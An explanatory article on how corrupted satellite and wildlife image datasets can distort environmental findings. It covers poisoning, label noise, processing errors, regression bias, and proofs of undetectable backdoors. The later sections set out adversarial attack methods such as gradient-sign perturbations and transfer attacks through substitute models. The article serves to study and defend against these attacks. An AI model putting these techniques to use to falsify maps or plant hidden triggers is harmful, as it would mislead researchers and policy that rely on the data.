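# Corrupted public image datasets and their effect on environmental research

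## How public images become environmental findings

Corrupted public image datasets are shared collections of satellite scenes, wildlife photographs and similar pictures that misrepresent what a sensor or camera observed. The fault may be in the images, their labels or their metadata (the record of date, place, units and processing accompanying each file). The term "corruption" covers both deliberate and accidental changes.

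Ecologists, hydrologists and foresters take many of their measurements from pictures they did not collect. They often use machine-learning models, programs that learn a task from examples, to interpret these pictures. In its annual report, the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2025), the European Union's portal for Sentinel satellite images, reported nearly 80 petabytes of data online in 2024 and almost 290,000 registered users, up from 84,000. People who download these images have usually had no part in processing them and may never see the places they show.

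### Public collections and the people who change them

Optical satellites, such as the American Landsat series and the European Sentinel-2, record reflected sunlight in several bands, including infrared, but clouds can hide the ground from them. Radar satellites such as Sentinel-1 send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They are useful for mapping floods because still water reflects the pulses away from the satellite and appears dark in the images.

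Researchers also share images that are already labelled. Labelled benchmark sets are used to train and compare models. EuroSAT, for instance, holds 27,000 small cut-outs of Sentinel-2 scenes sorted into ten types of land cover. Camera-trap archives hold photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras and labelled with species names by experts or volunteers. On citizen-science platforms such as iNaturalist, members of the public upload photographs of plants and animals and help identify one another's finds.

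Pretrained geospatial models are a newer kind of shared resource. One team trains a general model on satellite images of much of the planet, and other people adapt it to their own tasks, often using embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise each location. Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026), in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, rated 89 such models, including Google's AlphaEarth and the open model Tessera. People who use these models depend on images they have never handled. In a small survey that accompanied the ratings, one of eleven conservation scientists said it was hard to find good training data without turning to sources that relied on remote sensing and so might already have gone into the model.

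A file can change several times between the sensor and the finding. The provider, such as the European Space Agency (ESA) for Sentinel-2, calibrates the raw signal and sometimes revises its method. A repackager cuts scenes into tiles, rescales or compresses them, adds labels and publishes the result as a new dataset. A host such as Google Earth Engine stores a copy and may convert the values before serving them. Finally, the user masks out clouds, resizes the images and merges them with other sources. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* that a dataset's developers may know about shortcomings that the scientist training a model on it knows nothing about, because the field had no standard way to document them.

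### From images to a published conclusion

*Global drivers of forest loss at 1 km resolution* (Sims, Stanimirova and colleagues, 2024) is an example of how these resources combine. It maps the causes of tree cover loss worldwide between 2001 and 2022. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, produced the study with Google DeepMind and other partners.

Sims and colleagues began with another group's map, the University of Maryland's Global Forest Change, which marks where satellite records show a loss of tree cover, in pixels about 30 metres across. Assigning a class to every pixel of an image, such as loss or no loss in this map, is called segmentation. They divided the map into cells about one kilometre wide and asked which of seven causes explained most of the loss in each cell. The causes included permanent agriculture, shifting cultivation (temporary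 clearing followed by regrowth), logging and wildfire.

Nine trained analysts then labelled the sample cells, using high-resolution imagery to record the main cause of loss and how confident they were in that judgement. Senior analysts reviewed each plot. The first round produced 5,179 plots, and the team added another 2,607 to improve the model's classifications. It then dropped 831 plots because the analysts had low confidence in them or because the apparent forest loss was an artefact, for example of cloud. That left 6,955 labelled plots for training.

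The team used these plots to train a neural network to predict the cause of forest loss in a cell. Its inputs were Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, elevation, population, and several existing maps of fires, mines and land cover. The team then ran the network on every cell in the world with enough forest loss to classify, which produced a map.

To check the map, analysts interpreted a separate random sample of 3,574 plots. Their interpretations served as reference data, which can also come from field observation. The map agreed with these data 90.5% of the time, with agreement ranging from 82.8% in Southeast Asia to 94.1% in the region covering Russia and the rest of mainland Asia.

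Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, so researchers also report recall and precision. Recall is the share of true cases that a model finds, and precision is the share of its positive calls that are right. Remote-sensing researchers often call these "producer's accuracy" and "user's accuracy", respectively. If a region has 100 cells of wildfire loss, and a model marks 90 cells as wildfire and is right about 80 of them, its recall is 80% and its precision is about 89%. In the forest-loss map, both measures exceeded 90% for permanent agriculture, logging and wildfire, but were lower for rarer causes such as settlements and storms.

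In the last steps, researchers compute a statistic from the map and draw a conclusion from it. A downstream estimate is a scientific quantity that researchers compute from a model's outputs, such as flooded area or the number of species at a site. Here the downstream estimate was the share of forest loss due to each cause, and permanent agriculture had the largest share, at about 35%. In an update that runs to 2025, WRI reports that 34% of all tree cover loss, or 182 million hectares, was probably permanent, and links the results to policies on farming, logging and trade. Total loss was 541 million hectares, so a shift of one percentage point from one cause to another reassigns more than five million hectares.

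Honest choices about labels can change such figures substantially. In an earlier global map, shifting cultivation accounted for 95% of Africa's forest loss, compared with 39% in the new one. Sims and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the earlier team counting many kinds of small-scale farming as shifting cultivation. Permanent agriculture was the leading cause in Africa in the version with data through 2022, but shifting cultivation leads in WRI's update, by 50% to 42%. Sims and colleagues explain in their public data record that the team adds years of data, revises labels and retrains the model between versions, so the reversal may have more than one cause. Nothing published with the map suggests corruption, but corrupted labels would also affect a finding this sensitive to labelling.

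### Four places where corruption can enter

A false image or label could alter the result of the forest-loss study at four points, and most environmental research that uses image models has the same four.

| Entry point | What it is in the forest-loss study | What corruption there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Satellite pictures of the 6,955 labelled plots | Teach the model a false link between appearance and cause |
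| Training labels | The analysts' judgements about those plots | Teach the model the wrong answer for a class or a region |
| Images being analysed | Satellite pictures of all the other cells with forest loss | Lead a sound model to misread particular places |
| Reference data | The 3,574 plots for checking the map | Give a wrong map a good score, or a good map a poor one |

One bad source can affect more than one of these points. The Sentinel-2 archive supplies both the training images and the images being analysed, and an error in the Maryland map would affect which cells the team examines. Sims and colleagues used the reference plots both to assess the map and to calculate their headline shares, so false entries there would have directly changed the published percentages, even with a perfect model.

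### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and label noise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks first by the type of AI system, either predictive (which includes image classifiers) or generative, and then by whether they happen during training or after the model is in use. Its category of image data includes radar and hyperspectral images as well as ordinary photographs, so the terms also apply to satellite work.

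Evasion means altering the images that an already trained model analyses. A landowner might alter a satellite tile so that a monitoring model classifies a fresh clearing as standing forest. The alteration can be an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the model produce a wrong output, which a person may not be able to see. Evasion does not change the model, which would still classify an unaltered copy of the tile correctly.

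Poisoning means altering the images or labels that a model learns from. Suppose somebody adds several hundred pictures of oil-palm plantations to an open training set under the label "natural forest". Models trained on the set may overstate the area of natural forest wherever oil palm grows. Vassilev and colleagues call this "data poisoning" to distinguish it from direct tampering with a model, which they also count as poisoning. They call attacks that change only the labels "label flipping".

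An attacker can poison training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In a poisoned training set, every picture with a small white square in one corner might carry the label "forest". A model trained on it would map land normally, except that it would also label a clearing as forest if the image contained the white square. The attacker therefore needs access to the training data and, later, to the images being analysed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires both.

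Label noise means wrong labels in a training set, whatever their cause. Volunteers create it by accident when they mistake leopards for cheetahs in blurred night-time photographs. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) cites earlier work in which up to 30% of labels were wrong.

The NIST vocabulary leaves two gaps for environmental research. Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental flaws, which leaves out ordinary label noise. They also list six capabilities that an attacker might have, such as control of the training data or of the model, but the list does not include control of the reference data that scientists use to check a map.

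### Attacks, well-meant edits and processing errors

The same damage to a dataset can have different causes. One is a deliberate attack by someone who wants the record to be false. McGovern and colleagues describe a case in which someone hacked mPing, a system that gathers weather observations from the public, and entered a long line of wind reports that traced the border of Alabama.

A well-meant edit is a change made for a good reason that misleads people who do not know about it. For example, a wildlife platform may blur the coordinates of a threatened species to protect it from poachers, and a researcher who takes the blurred positions as exact will place the animals in the wrong habitat. Processing errors change the data's meaning unintentionally, and include mismatched units, swapped bands, and spreadsheet labels that slip by one row.

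A change to Sentinel-2 data shows how a sensible edit can lead to an error. Very dark surfaces sometimes produced negative values, and ESA's processing had forced these into a fixed range, which lost some information. To preserve those values, ESA added an offset to new files from 25 January 2022 and recorded it in the metadata, according to *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*, a notice on its user forum. Google describes the effect as a shift of 1,000 in the stored numbers and offers a separate collection that returns newer scenes to the old range. According to Sentinel Hub's *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and dnFormat*, Sentinel Hub adjusts the numbers by default, and users must request the original values.

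The new files were accurate when read with their metadata, but a researcher who ignored the metadata could make a large error. NDVI, a standard index of plant greenness, divides the difference between near-infrared and red light by their sum. In an invented example, a pixel with stored values of 3,000 in near-infrared and 400 in red has an NDVI of 2,600/3,400, or 0.76. Adding 1,000 to both values reduces it to 2,600/5,400, or 0.48. A researcher who combined scenes from before and after the change without removing this offset would see the NDVI of healthy vegetation fall by more than a third, even if the plants had not changed. Subtracting 1,000 from values that a host had already adjusted would cause the opposite error. In *Sentinel-2 product upgrade*, the Copernicus Australasia Regional Data Hub warned users of a "high risk" to their processing and derived products.

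The example also shows that accidental errors do not always cancel out. This one would shift every affected pixel in the same direction from a particular date, which would look like a real trend.

### Silent corruption and possible motives

Corruption is silent when the pipeline runs and the scores look normal but the finding is wrong. Much corruption is not silent, and Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning which degrades a whole model usually shows up in accuracy, precision and recall. Damage to one small class is harder to detect because that class contributes few of the test images, so a model can have a high overall score and still give a false share for a rare habitat. Backdoors are even harder to detect. Berghoff and colleagues explain that natural images almost never contain the trigger, so the model's accuracy on untampered images stays the same.

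A mistake can also go unnoticed if it appears in both the training labels and the reference data. In the forest-loss study, the analysts collected the two sets of plots independently but followed similar rules of interpretation. If they had consistently mistaken one land use for another, the map and the reference data would have contained the same error. Comparison with field observations can help catch such mistakes. Of the eleven scientists surveyed by Young and colleagues, nine said they made such comparisons, and ten said they checked outputs by eye against high-resolution imagery.

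Who might want a false finding depends on what the finding is used to decide. The EU Deforestation Regulation bars certain commodities from the European market if they come from recently deforested land, so a supplier could gain from a map that showed a new plantation as old farmland. Sellers of forest carbon credits could profit from an overstated forest area, and a developer from a wildlife survey that missed a protected species. A government might want to report less forest loss, while a researcher might prefer a more striking figure. McGovern and colleagues discuss insurance fraud as a reason to file false reports of severe weather, citing an estimate that about 10% of weather-related claims are fraudulent. These motives are not evidence that anyone has tampered with an image collection, and some vandals, perhaps including whoever drew the outline of Alabama in wind reports, may have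 nothing to gain.

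## Why a finding can change while accuracy stays high

A change to an image can be too small to see and still alter a model's output, and a modest number of wrong outputs can produce a false trend or policy effect while overall accuracy hardly changes. Both effects follow from simple arithmetic, but they need not occur together. For example, mislabelled training data can distort a finding even when the images are unaltered.

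### How tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. A colour image 64 pixels square, the size of a EuroSAT cut-out, contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "cleared" and a negative one "forest". In an ordinary 8-bit image, the smallest possible change in a pixel's value, e, is 1/255, which nobody would notice.

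An attacker who knows the weights can lower each pixel that has a positive weight by e and raise each pixel that has a negative weight by e. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, so the total shift is e times the sum of the absolute weights:

12,288 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.48

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If each pixel moves up or down by e at random, the typical shift in the score grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here that shift is √12,288 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 111 times smaller than the shift from the attack. A clearing with a score of 0.4 would drop to −0.08 under the attack and be classified as "forest", but noise would almost always change its score by less than 0.01.

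Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adding more inputs increases the combined effect of a change without making the change to any one pixel larger. This matters for satellite images because they have many bands. With all 13 Sentinel-2 bands on the same scale, the tile would hold 53,248 numbers, and the same invisible step would shift the score by about 2.1.

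Processing errors fall between noise and an attack in how much they shift the score. An offset of size e that raises every pixel equally, like the one ESA added to Sentinel-2 files, shifts the score by e times the sum of the signed weights. If 60% of the weights in the 12,288-input example were positive, an offset of 1/255 would shift the score by about 0.10. That is a fifth of the attacker's shift but 22 times the shift from noise.

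### How far this carries over to deep networks

Deep networks pass an image through many layers and are not linear overall, but a straight-line approximation may still be useful close to any one image. Its slopes are the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in place of the weights and moves every pixel by e in whichever direction increases the model's error.

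With e set to 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered handwritten digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. The digit images are nearly black and white, so they stay readable after large changes. Retraining the deeper network on altered digits cut its error rate on them to 17.9%. Retraining it instead on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as expected if noise rarely points in the harmful direction.

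Later work found that linearity is only part of the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that an image and its altered copy usually lie on different linear pieces of the network. The output also bends more along the direction of attack than along a random direction. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time do better than attacks that take one large step. If the network were truly linear, the single large step would be the best possible attack.

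The prediction about the number of inputs has held up better. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained 192 networks on the same photographs at four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels square. Larger images were easier to attack. For one of the sturdiest networks, trained to resist attacks on photographs of vegetable seeds, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell more than fivefold from the smallest size to the largest. They also found that real image classes violate the assumptions of the best-known geometric proofs that such attacks are inevitable, and they don't settle the underlying cause. The linear argument therefore explains why small coordinated changes are powerful, but researchers can't use it to work out how small a change would fool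 a particular forest model.

Ordinary noise offers a rough way to estimate that. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, began with a linear model and a correctly classified image. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel and recorded the error rate, μ. For a linear model, these two numbers fix the distance from the clean image to the nearest misclassified one:

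distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, which for 1% is −2.33. If σ is 0.1 and the model is wrong on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. For an image with 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. For the 12,288-number tile, the ratio would be 48. A model that rarely fails under heavy noise can therefore still have an error very close to the original image that noise will almost never land on.

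Ford and colleagues then measured both quantities for several deep networks on two standard photograph collections, and most images fell near the linear prediction. A network they had trained on adversarial images departed from it the most, with errors farther from the images than predicted. They concluded that weakness under noise and weakness under attack are signs of the same fault. A satellite model that makes errors on a grainy scene probably also has adversarial perturbations close to its clean scenes.

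### From missed clearings to a false policy effect

To become a false finding, wrong outputs have to change a total or a comparison. The area that a map shows for a class has two parts, the true area that the model finds and the other land that it marks by mistake:

mapped area = true area × recall + remaining area × false-alarm rate

A hypothetical region of 10,000 km² lost 200 km² of forest, and a model wrongly marks 0.2% of the remaining 9,800 km² as loss. Corruption then reduces the model's recall from 0.90 to 0.60.

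| | Recall 0.90 | Recall 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| True loss that the model finds | 180 km² | 120 km² |
| False alarms | 19.6 km² | 19.6 km² |
| Mapped loss | 199.6 km² | 139.6 km² |
| Land in the wrong class | 39.6 km² | 99.6 km² |
| Overall accuracy | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 90.2% | 86.0% |

Mapped loss falls by 30%, but accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points because standing forest makes up 98% of the land. A map showing no loss would be 98% accurate. The first map's total is nearly exact only because 20 km² of missed loss happens to offset 19.6 km² of false alarms. False alarms can distort the total just as easily, since their rate applies to the much larger area of standing forest. If that rate rose from 0.2% to 0.5% while recall stayed at 0.90, mapped loss would rise by 15% and accuracy would still be 99.3%.

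If recall dropped in a particular year, the map would show a fall in deforestation from that year. If it dropped only inside protected areas, protection would appear to work. Suppose that protected areas cover a tenth of the region and lose forest at the same 2% rate as everywhere else, so protection has no effect. With recall at 0.60 inside them and 0.90 outside, the map shows losses of 1.4% inside and 2.0% outside, so protection seems to cut forest loss by 30%.

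In this version, corruption lowers accuracy for the whole region only from 99.6% to 99.5%. Recall, which should expose the problem, falls only from 90% to 87%. To see the problem clearly, a researcher would have to calculate recall separately for protected land, and few test sets are large enough for that. A simple random sample of 3,500 plots would contain about seven with true forest loss inside protected areas. A sound model would find about six of them and the corrupted model about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

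### What measurement error does to a regression

Researchers usually test a policy with a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes when another variable changes. For example, the true relationship might be y = α + βx + ε, where y is forest loss, x is 1 for protected land and 0 for other land, β is the effect of protection, and ε covers everything else that affects forest loss.

A satellite map supplies only a flawed version of y. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, describe it with a standard model, in which measured y = θ + λy + u. The term θ is a constant offset, λ stretches or shrinks the true values, and u is whatever error remains. A regression on the measured values then gives, on average:

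estimated effect = λβ + cov(x, u) / var(x)

The last term is the covariance between x and the error, divided by the variance of x. It is zero when the error is uncorrelated with x. Which of these terms matters depends on the kind of error and on whether the satellite supplies y or x, the explanatory variable.

| Kind of error | Satellite map supplies the outcome | Satellite map supplies the explanatory variable |
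|---|---|---|
| Random: unrelated to either variable | No bias, but a less precise estimate | Estimate shrinks towards zero |
| Systematic: the same offset everywhere | No bias in the effect, though totals are wrong | No bias in the effect |
| Systematic: high values too low and low values too high (λ below 1) | Estimate shrinks by the factor λ | Tends to inflate the estimate |
| Differential: error in one variable depends on the other | Adds a false effect in either direction | Adds a false effect in either direction |

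Random error in an explanatory variable shrinks the estimated effect by a predictable amount. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true values, the estimated effect is 1/1.25, or 80%, of the real one. Differential error is worse because it can produce an estimated effect where there is no real one. In the protected-area example, β is zero, so λβ is zero and the whole estimate of −0.6 percentage points comes from the covariance term.

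Maps that sort land into "loss" and "no loss" never have purely random error, as Alix-Garcia and Millimet (2021), in *Remotely Incorrect?*, explain. The map can only err on a truly cleared pixel by missing the clearing, and on an uncleared one by inventing it, so the error always runs against the truth. Their equation for the probability that a map reports deforestation has the same form as the mapped-area equation above. With the figures from the forest example, it becomes:

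mapped share = 0.002 + 0.898 × true share

The multiplier is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and it corresponds to λ. If recall fell to 0.60 everywhere, the multiplier would be 0.598, and a policy that reduced forest loss from 2% to 1% of the land would appear to reduce it by only 0.6 percentage points. Corruption therefore tends to hide real effects when it is even across the map, and it creates false ones when it follows a policy's boundary.

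Alix-Garcia and Millimet found something close to the first case in Mexico, where the government paid landowners to conserve forest. They estimated that the satellite data missed half of all deforestation and almost never showed deforestation where there was none. After allowing for these errors, they estimated that the payments reduced the probability of deforestation by 1.4 percentage points. The usual method gave an estimate that was a third smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

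They also compared two public maps of Mexico's forests, made from similar Landsat images about a year apart. One showed forest on 36% of the land and the other on 19.5%. The gap varied with elevation, slope, forest type and the number of cloud-free images. Those factors also influence where people clear land and where governments create reserves, so a map can have differential error even if nobody has tampered with it. In their simulations, adding cloud cover and slope to the regression, a common remedy, did not remove the bias.

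Proctor and colleagues give a Brazilian example in which the people under study caused the error. In 2008 Brazil began to blacklist municipalities with high deforestation and to enforce the law there more strictly. Landholders there responded by cutting smaller patches, but Prodes, the government's satellite monitoring system, could not detect clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. The Prodes data therefore exaggerated the policy's success. In those data, the policy reduced deforestation by 0.50 percentage points, or nearly half. With MapBiomas, a finer map that detects smaller clearings, the estimated effect was more than 20% weaker.

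To see how common such errors are, Proctor and colleagues took satellite-based predictions of forest cover, income, road length and other variables for 40,000 one-kilometre cells across the United States. They ran 40 regressions twice, once with the predictions and once with better measurements. The median error in the estimated effect was 10% when the predictions were the outcome and 23% when they were the explanatory variable. The 95% confidence intervals contained the better estimate less than a quarter of the time. Most of the bias came from differential error. The direction of the effect was still right in 99% of cases, so ordinary flaws in these data mostly distorted the size of real relationships. Someone who chose where to put the errors could distort a finding more, as the protected-area example shows.

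*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, which examines satellite data on African forests, points out that the bias can remain even when a policy is randomly assigned, if the measurement error depends on the policy. Random assignment makes the places with and without the policy comparable, but it does not make the map equally accurate in both groups.

In studies of change over time, even random errors look like real change. If two yearly maps are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, 9.5% of the pixels where nothing has happened will still change class between the maps, because one of the two will be wrong. In *Improving Estimates of Transitions from Satellite Data*, Torchiana, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022) warn that such errors can mislead researchers about deforestation and urban growth, and they offer a statistical correction.

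### Why a test set from the same source misses the fault

Researchers usually train a model on part of a labelled collection and test it on the rest. The test measures how often the model agrees with the collection's labels, which is the same as how often it is correct only if those labels are right.

In the forest example, the corrupted model missed 80 km² of real loss. Suppose it did so because that kind of clearing is labelled as standing forest in the collection. The test labels come from the same collection and contain the same mistake, so the model's errors on those 80 km² count as correct. Apparent recall is then 100%, because the model finds all 120 km² labelled as loss. Apparent accuracy is 99.8%, higher than the sound model's true accuracy of 99.6%. A researcher choosing between the two models on these scores would pick the corrupted one.

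Adding more test images from the same collection would only make the wrong score more precise. Repeating the split, as in cross-validation, doesn't correct the score either, because every portion contains the same mistake. In a poisoned collection, a backdoor can even raise the score, because the attacker's answer counts as correct on any held-out images that have the trigger and the attacker's label.

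Random mistakes in the test labels have the opposite effect and make a good model look bad. If reference labels for the same region were wrong for a random 2% of the land, they would show 392 km² of loss, half of it false, and a perfect map would appear to have a recall of only 50%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, used simulations to show how strongly such errors distort recall, precision and other scores, especially when a class is rare. With flawed reference labels, a classifier no better than a coin toss could also have a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that has been promoted as a reliable single measure for unbalanced classes.

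Flawed labels are not unusual. Foody cites a remote-sensing study in which expert interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases, and lists deliberate mislabelling as a possible cause of error. Labels made separately and under different rules can reveal a shared mistake and help correct the mapped area.

### What the undetectable-backdoor theorem assumes

Good independent labels can expose a model that misses ordinary clearings, but they are much less useful for detecting a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The proof depends on assumptions about who plants the backdoor, what the inspector can see and which mathematical problems are hard, so it does not cover every model or every attack.

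In the proof, the attacker trains the model, delivers a working classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can alter any input slightly and change the classifier's answer. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem does not cover an inspector with unlimited computing time.

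One method of tampering works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures, the codes software uses to prove who sent a message. The trainer adds a hidden check that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In a satellite tile, the signature could sit in the faintest digits of the pixel values. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and returns whatever the trainer wants. Without the trainer's signing key, finding even one input that triggers the override is as hard as forging a signature. Accuracy tests on held-out images therefore give the same results as they would without the check.

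This proof rests only on the assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The proof shows that the backdoor is hidden from an inspector who can only submit images and read the answers (a "black-box" test). Someone who examined the model's internal parts might notice the added check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger, "white-box" result, in which an inspector who sees every weight and all the training data still cannot detect the tampering. The trainer runs the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. The proof assumes that lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A similar construction assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data. Both apply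 to a narrow group of models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Environmental researchers mostly use much deeper networks with weights learned from data.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to some deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector detect the backdoor. These networks must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the image, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also has a different effect, letting the trainer make two very dissimilar images produce almost the same output. They also note a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions. An outsider without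 the key could efficiently find alterations at least as effective as the trainer's own, so the backdoor in that construction gave its owner no special power.

None of these proofs covers an outsider who slips bad pictures into a public dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too.

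That is some reassurance for users of public datasets, but it has conditions. The defender needs full access to the model and plenty of inputs already sorted by whether they set off the backdoor. An ecologist who suspects nothing will not have inputs sorted this way. Kaneko's proof is about working out the trigger rule and does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It also does not cover attacks in which the poisoner computes changes to the training images themselves to suit a secret trigger.

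## Experiments that alter the images being analysed

Researchers have repeatedly tested evasion on aerial and satellite images in the laboratory. In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) credit Czaja and colleagues with the first such study of satellite images, in 2018. Later experiments differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about the model and in how the altered image looks. In every experiment below, the researchers made the changes themselves. They nearly always altered the image files, but in one test they altered the scene in front of the camera.

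### Computing a perturbation from a gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training images. An attacker can use almost the same calculation to increase the error by keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixels of one image.

The attacker runs the image through the model, measures the error against the correct label and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel one step in the harmful direction and stops. Iterative methods repeat the whole cycle on the altered image:

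new image = clip(current image + α × sign of the gradient)

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps the pixel values within the valid range. Many methods also limit the total change to any pixel. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, such as "forest", so the attacker instead reduces the error measured against that answer.

Xu and Ghamisi tried both versions on AID, a collection of 10,000 aerial images from Google Earth in 30 classes. A network called DenseNet121 misclassified 55% of the test images after one step and 99.5% after five steps of the same size. Five steps can change a pixel more than one step can, so recomputing the gradient may not explain the whole difference.

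This is a "white-box" attack, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights. Anyone can obtain them if a research group publishes its model.

### Attacks that transfer from a substitute

An attacker who cannot see the model can train a substitute, use it to compute the perturbation, and try that perturbation on the real target. This "black-box" attack often works because different networks rely on similar features. Xu and Ghamisi focused on the early layers, which respond to fine spatial detail and behave similarly in networks of different designs.

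One attack used a substitute network to alter images so that a different network, the target, would misclassify them. It blended training images from ten classes into one composite. It then altered a test image until the substitute's early layers responded to it much as they did to the composite, while also pushing the substitute towards a wrong label. One test used UC Merced, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs of 21 kinds of land use, with ResNet18 as the substitute and Inception-v3 as the target. Pushing only on the label made Inception-v3 misclassify 32% of the images. Matching the early-layer responses as well raised this to 65%, and carrying over part of the direction of change from earlier steps raised it to 71%. Much of the weakness that these two networks share therefore seems to lie in their early layers.

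Xu and Ghamisi used ResNet18 to alter a set of test images, published the altered set, and tested 15 other networks on it. The networks' accuracy fell from 90–98% to 17–41% on the UC Merced dataset and from 88–96% to 6–23% on the AID dataset.

They also attacked land-cover segmentation, using five test images each from Vaihingen in Germany and Zurich. For 13 networks that were not used to compute the perturbation, average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 69–84% to 15–48% in Vaihingen and from 66–83% to 32–67% in Zurich. One network labelled most pixels as low vegetation in Vaihingen and as buildings in Zurich, so estimates of built-up land based on its maps would have been too low in Vaihingen and far too high in Zurich.

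The substitutes in these tests had learned from the same images as the targets, which helps an attacker. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured the effect of such knowledge in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. They attacked a small network that classified everyday photographs with 73% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 8% when they had full knowledge of the network, to 10% when they had the same training data and design but not the weights, and to 18% when they had neither the data nor the design. Keeping the network's details secret therefore gave little protection in this test, though they caution that results will vary between models.

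Xu and Ghamisi call their altered images "universal" because they work across many models, although each image has its own perturbation. More often, the term means a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image. The attacker searches for a pattern that increases the model's error over many images at once. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) reports a high success rate for this kind of pattern. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes another for radar images that works on many network designs. Someone tampering with a whole archive could compute such a pattern once and add it to every file.

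More recent work covers larger models. *GeoThreat* (2026) presents transferable attacks on remote-sensing vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines geospatial foundation models under shifts in the data rather than under attack. Foundation models could make attacks easier to transfer, since an attacker could use a published base model as the substitute for any model built on it.

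### Attacks compared with noise and bad weather

Mei and colleagues also tested the same models against both attacks and natural noise in a benchmark published in the *Journal of Remote Sensing* in 2024. They trained 23 classifiers on half of AID and tested them on the other half. The natural noise consisted of four kinds of pixel noise plus simulated rain, snow and fog, each at five strengths. They ran five digital attacks, using each network in turn as the substitute and as the target.

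The strongest white-box attack cut even the best classifiers' accuracy to below 0.05%. Under a mild one-step attack, most classifiers stayed above 50% accuracy when the attacker had their weights, and the attack had almost no effect on other models. Larger steps pushed most classifiers below 30%. Perturbations transferred well between versions of the same design, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but poorly between convolutional networks, which build up an answer from local patterns, and transformers, which compare distant parts of an image from the start.

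Mei and colleagues did not match the strength of the noise to that of the attacks, so their scores cannot be used to work out how much worse an attack is than equally strong noise. However, they show that performance in bad weather is a poor guide to resistance to attacks. A transformer called Swin-T ranked first under fog, rain and snow but was not among the top five under either of two iterative attacks. Performance under pixel noise may be a better guide, as Ford and colleagues' work would suggest. ResNeXt-50, the network that coped best with random noise, also ranked first under both of those attacks.

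Mei and colleagues also tested 20 object detectors, in some tests using printed patterns in a 1:400 scale model of a scene with aircraft. One pattern, computed using a small detector, hid all the aircraft from seven other detectors, even though it was in the background and did not cover them.

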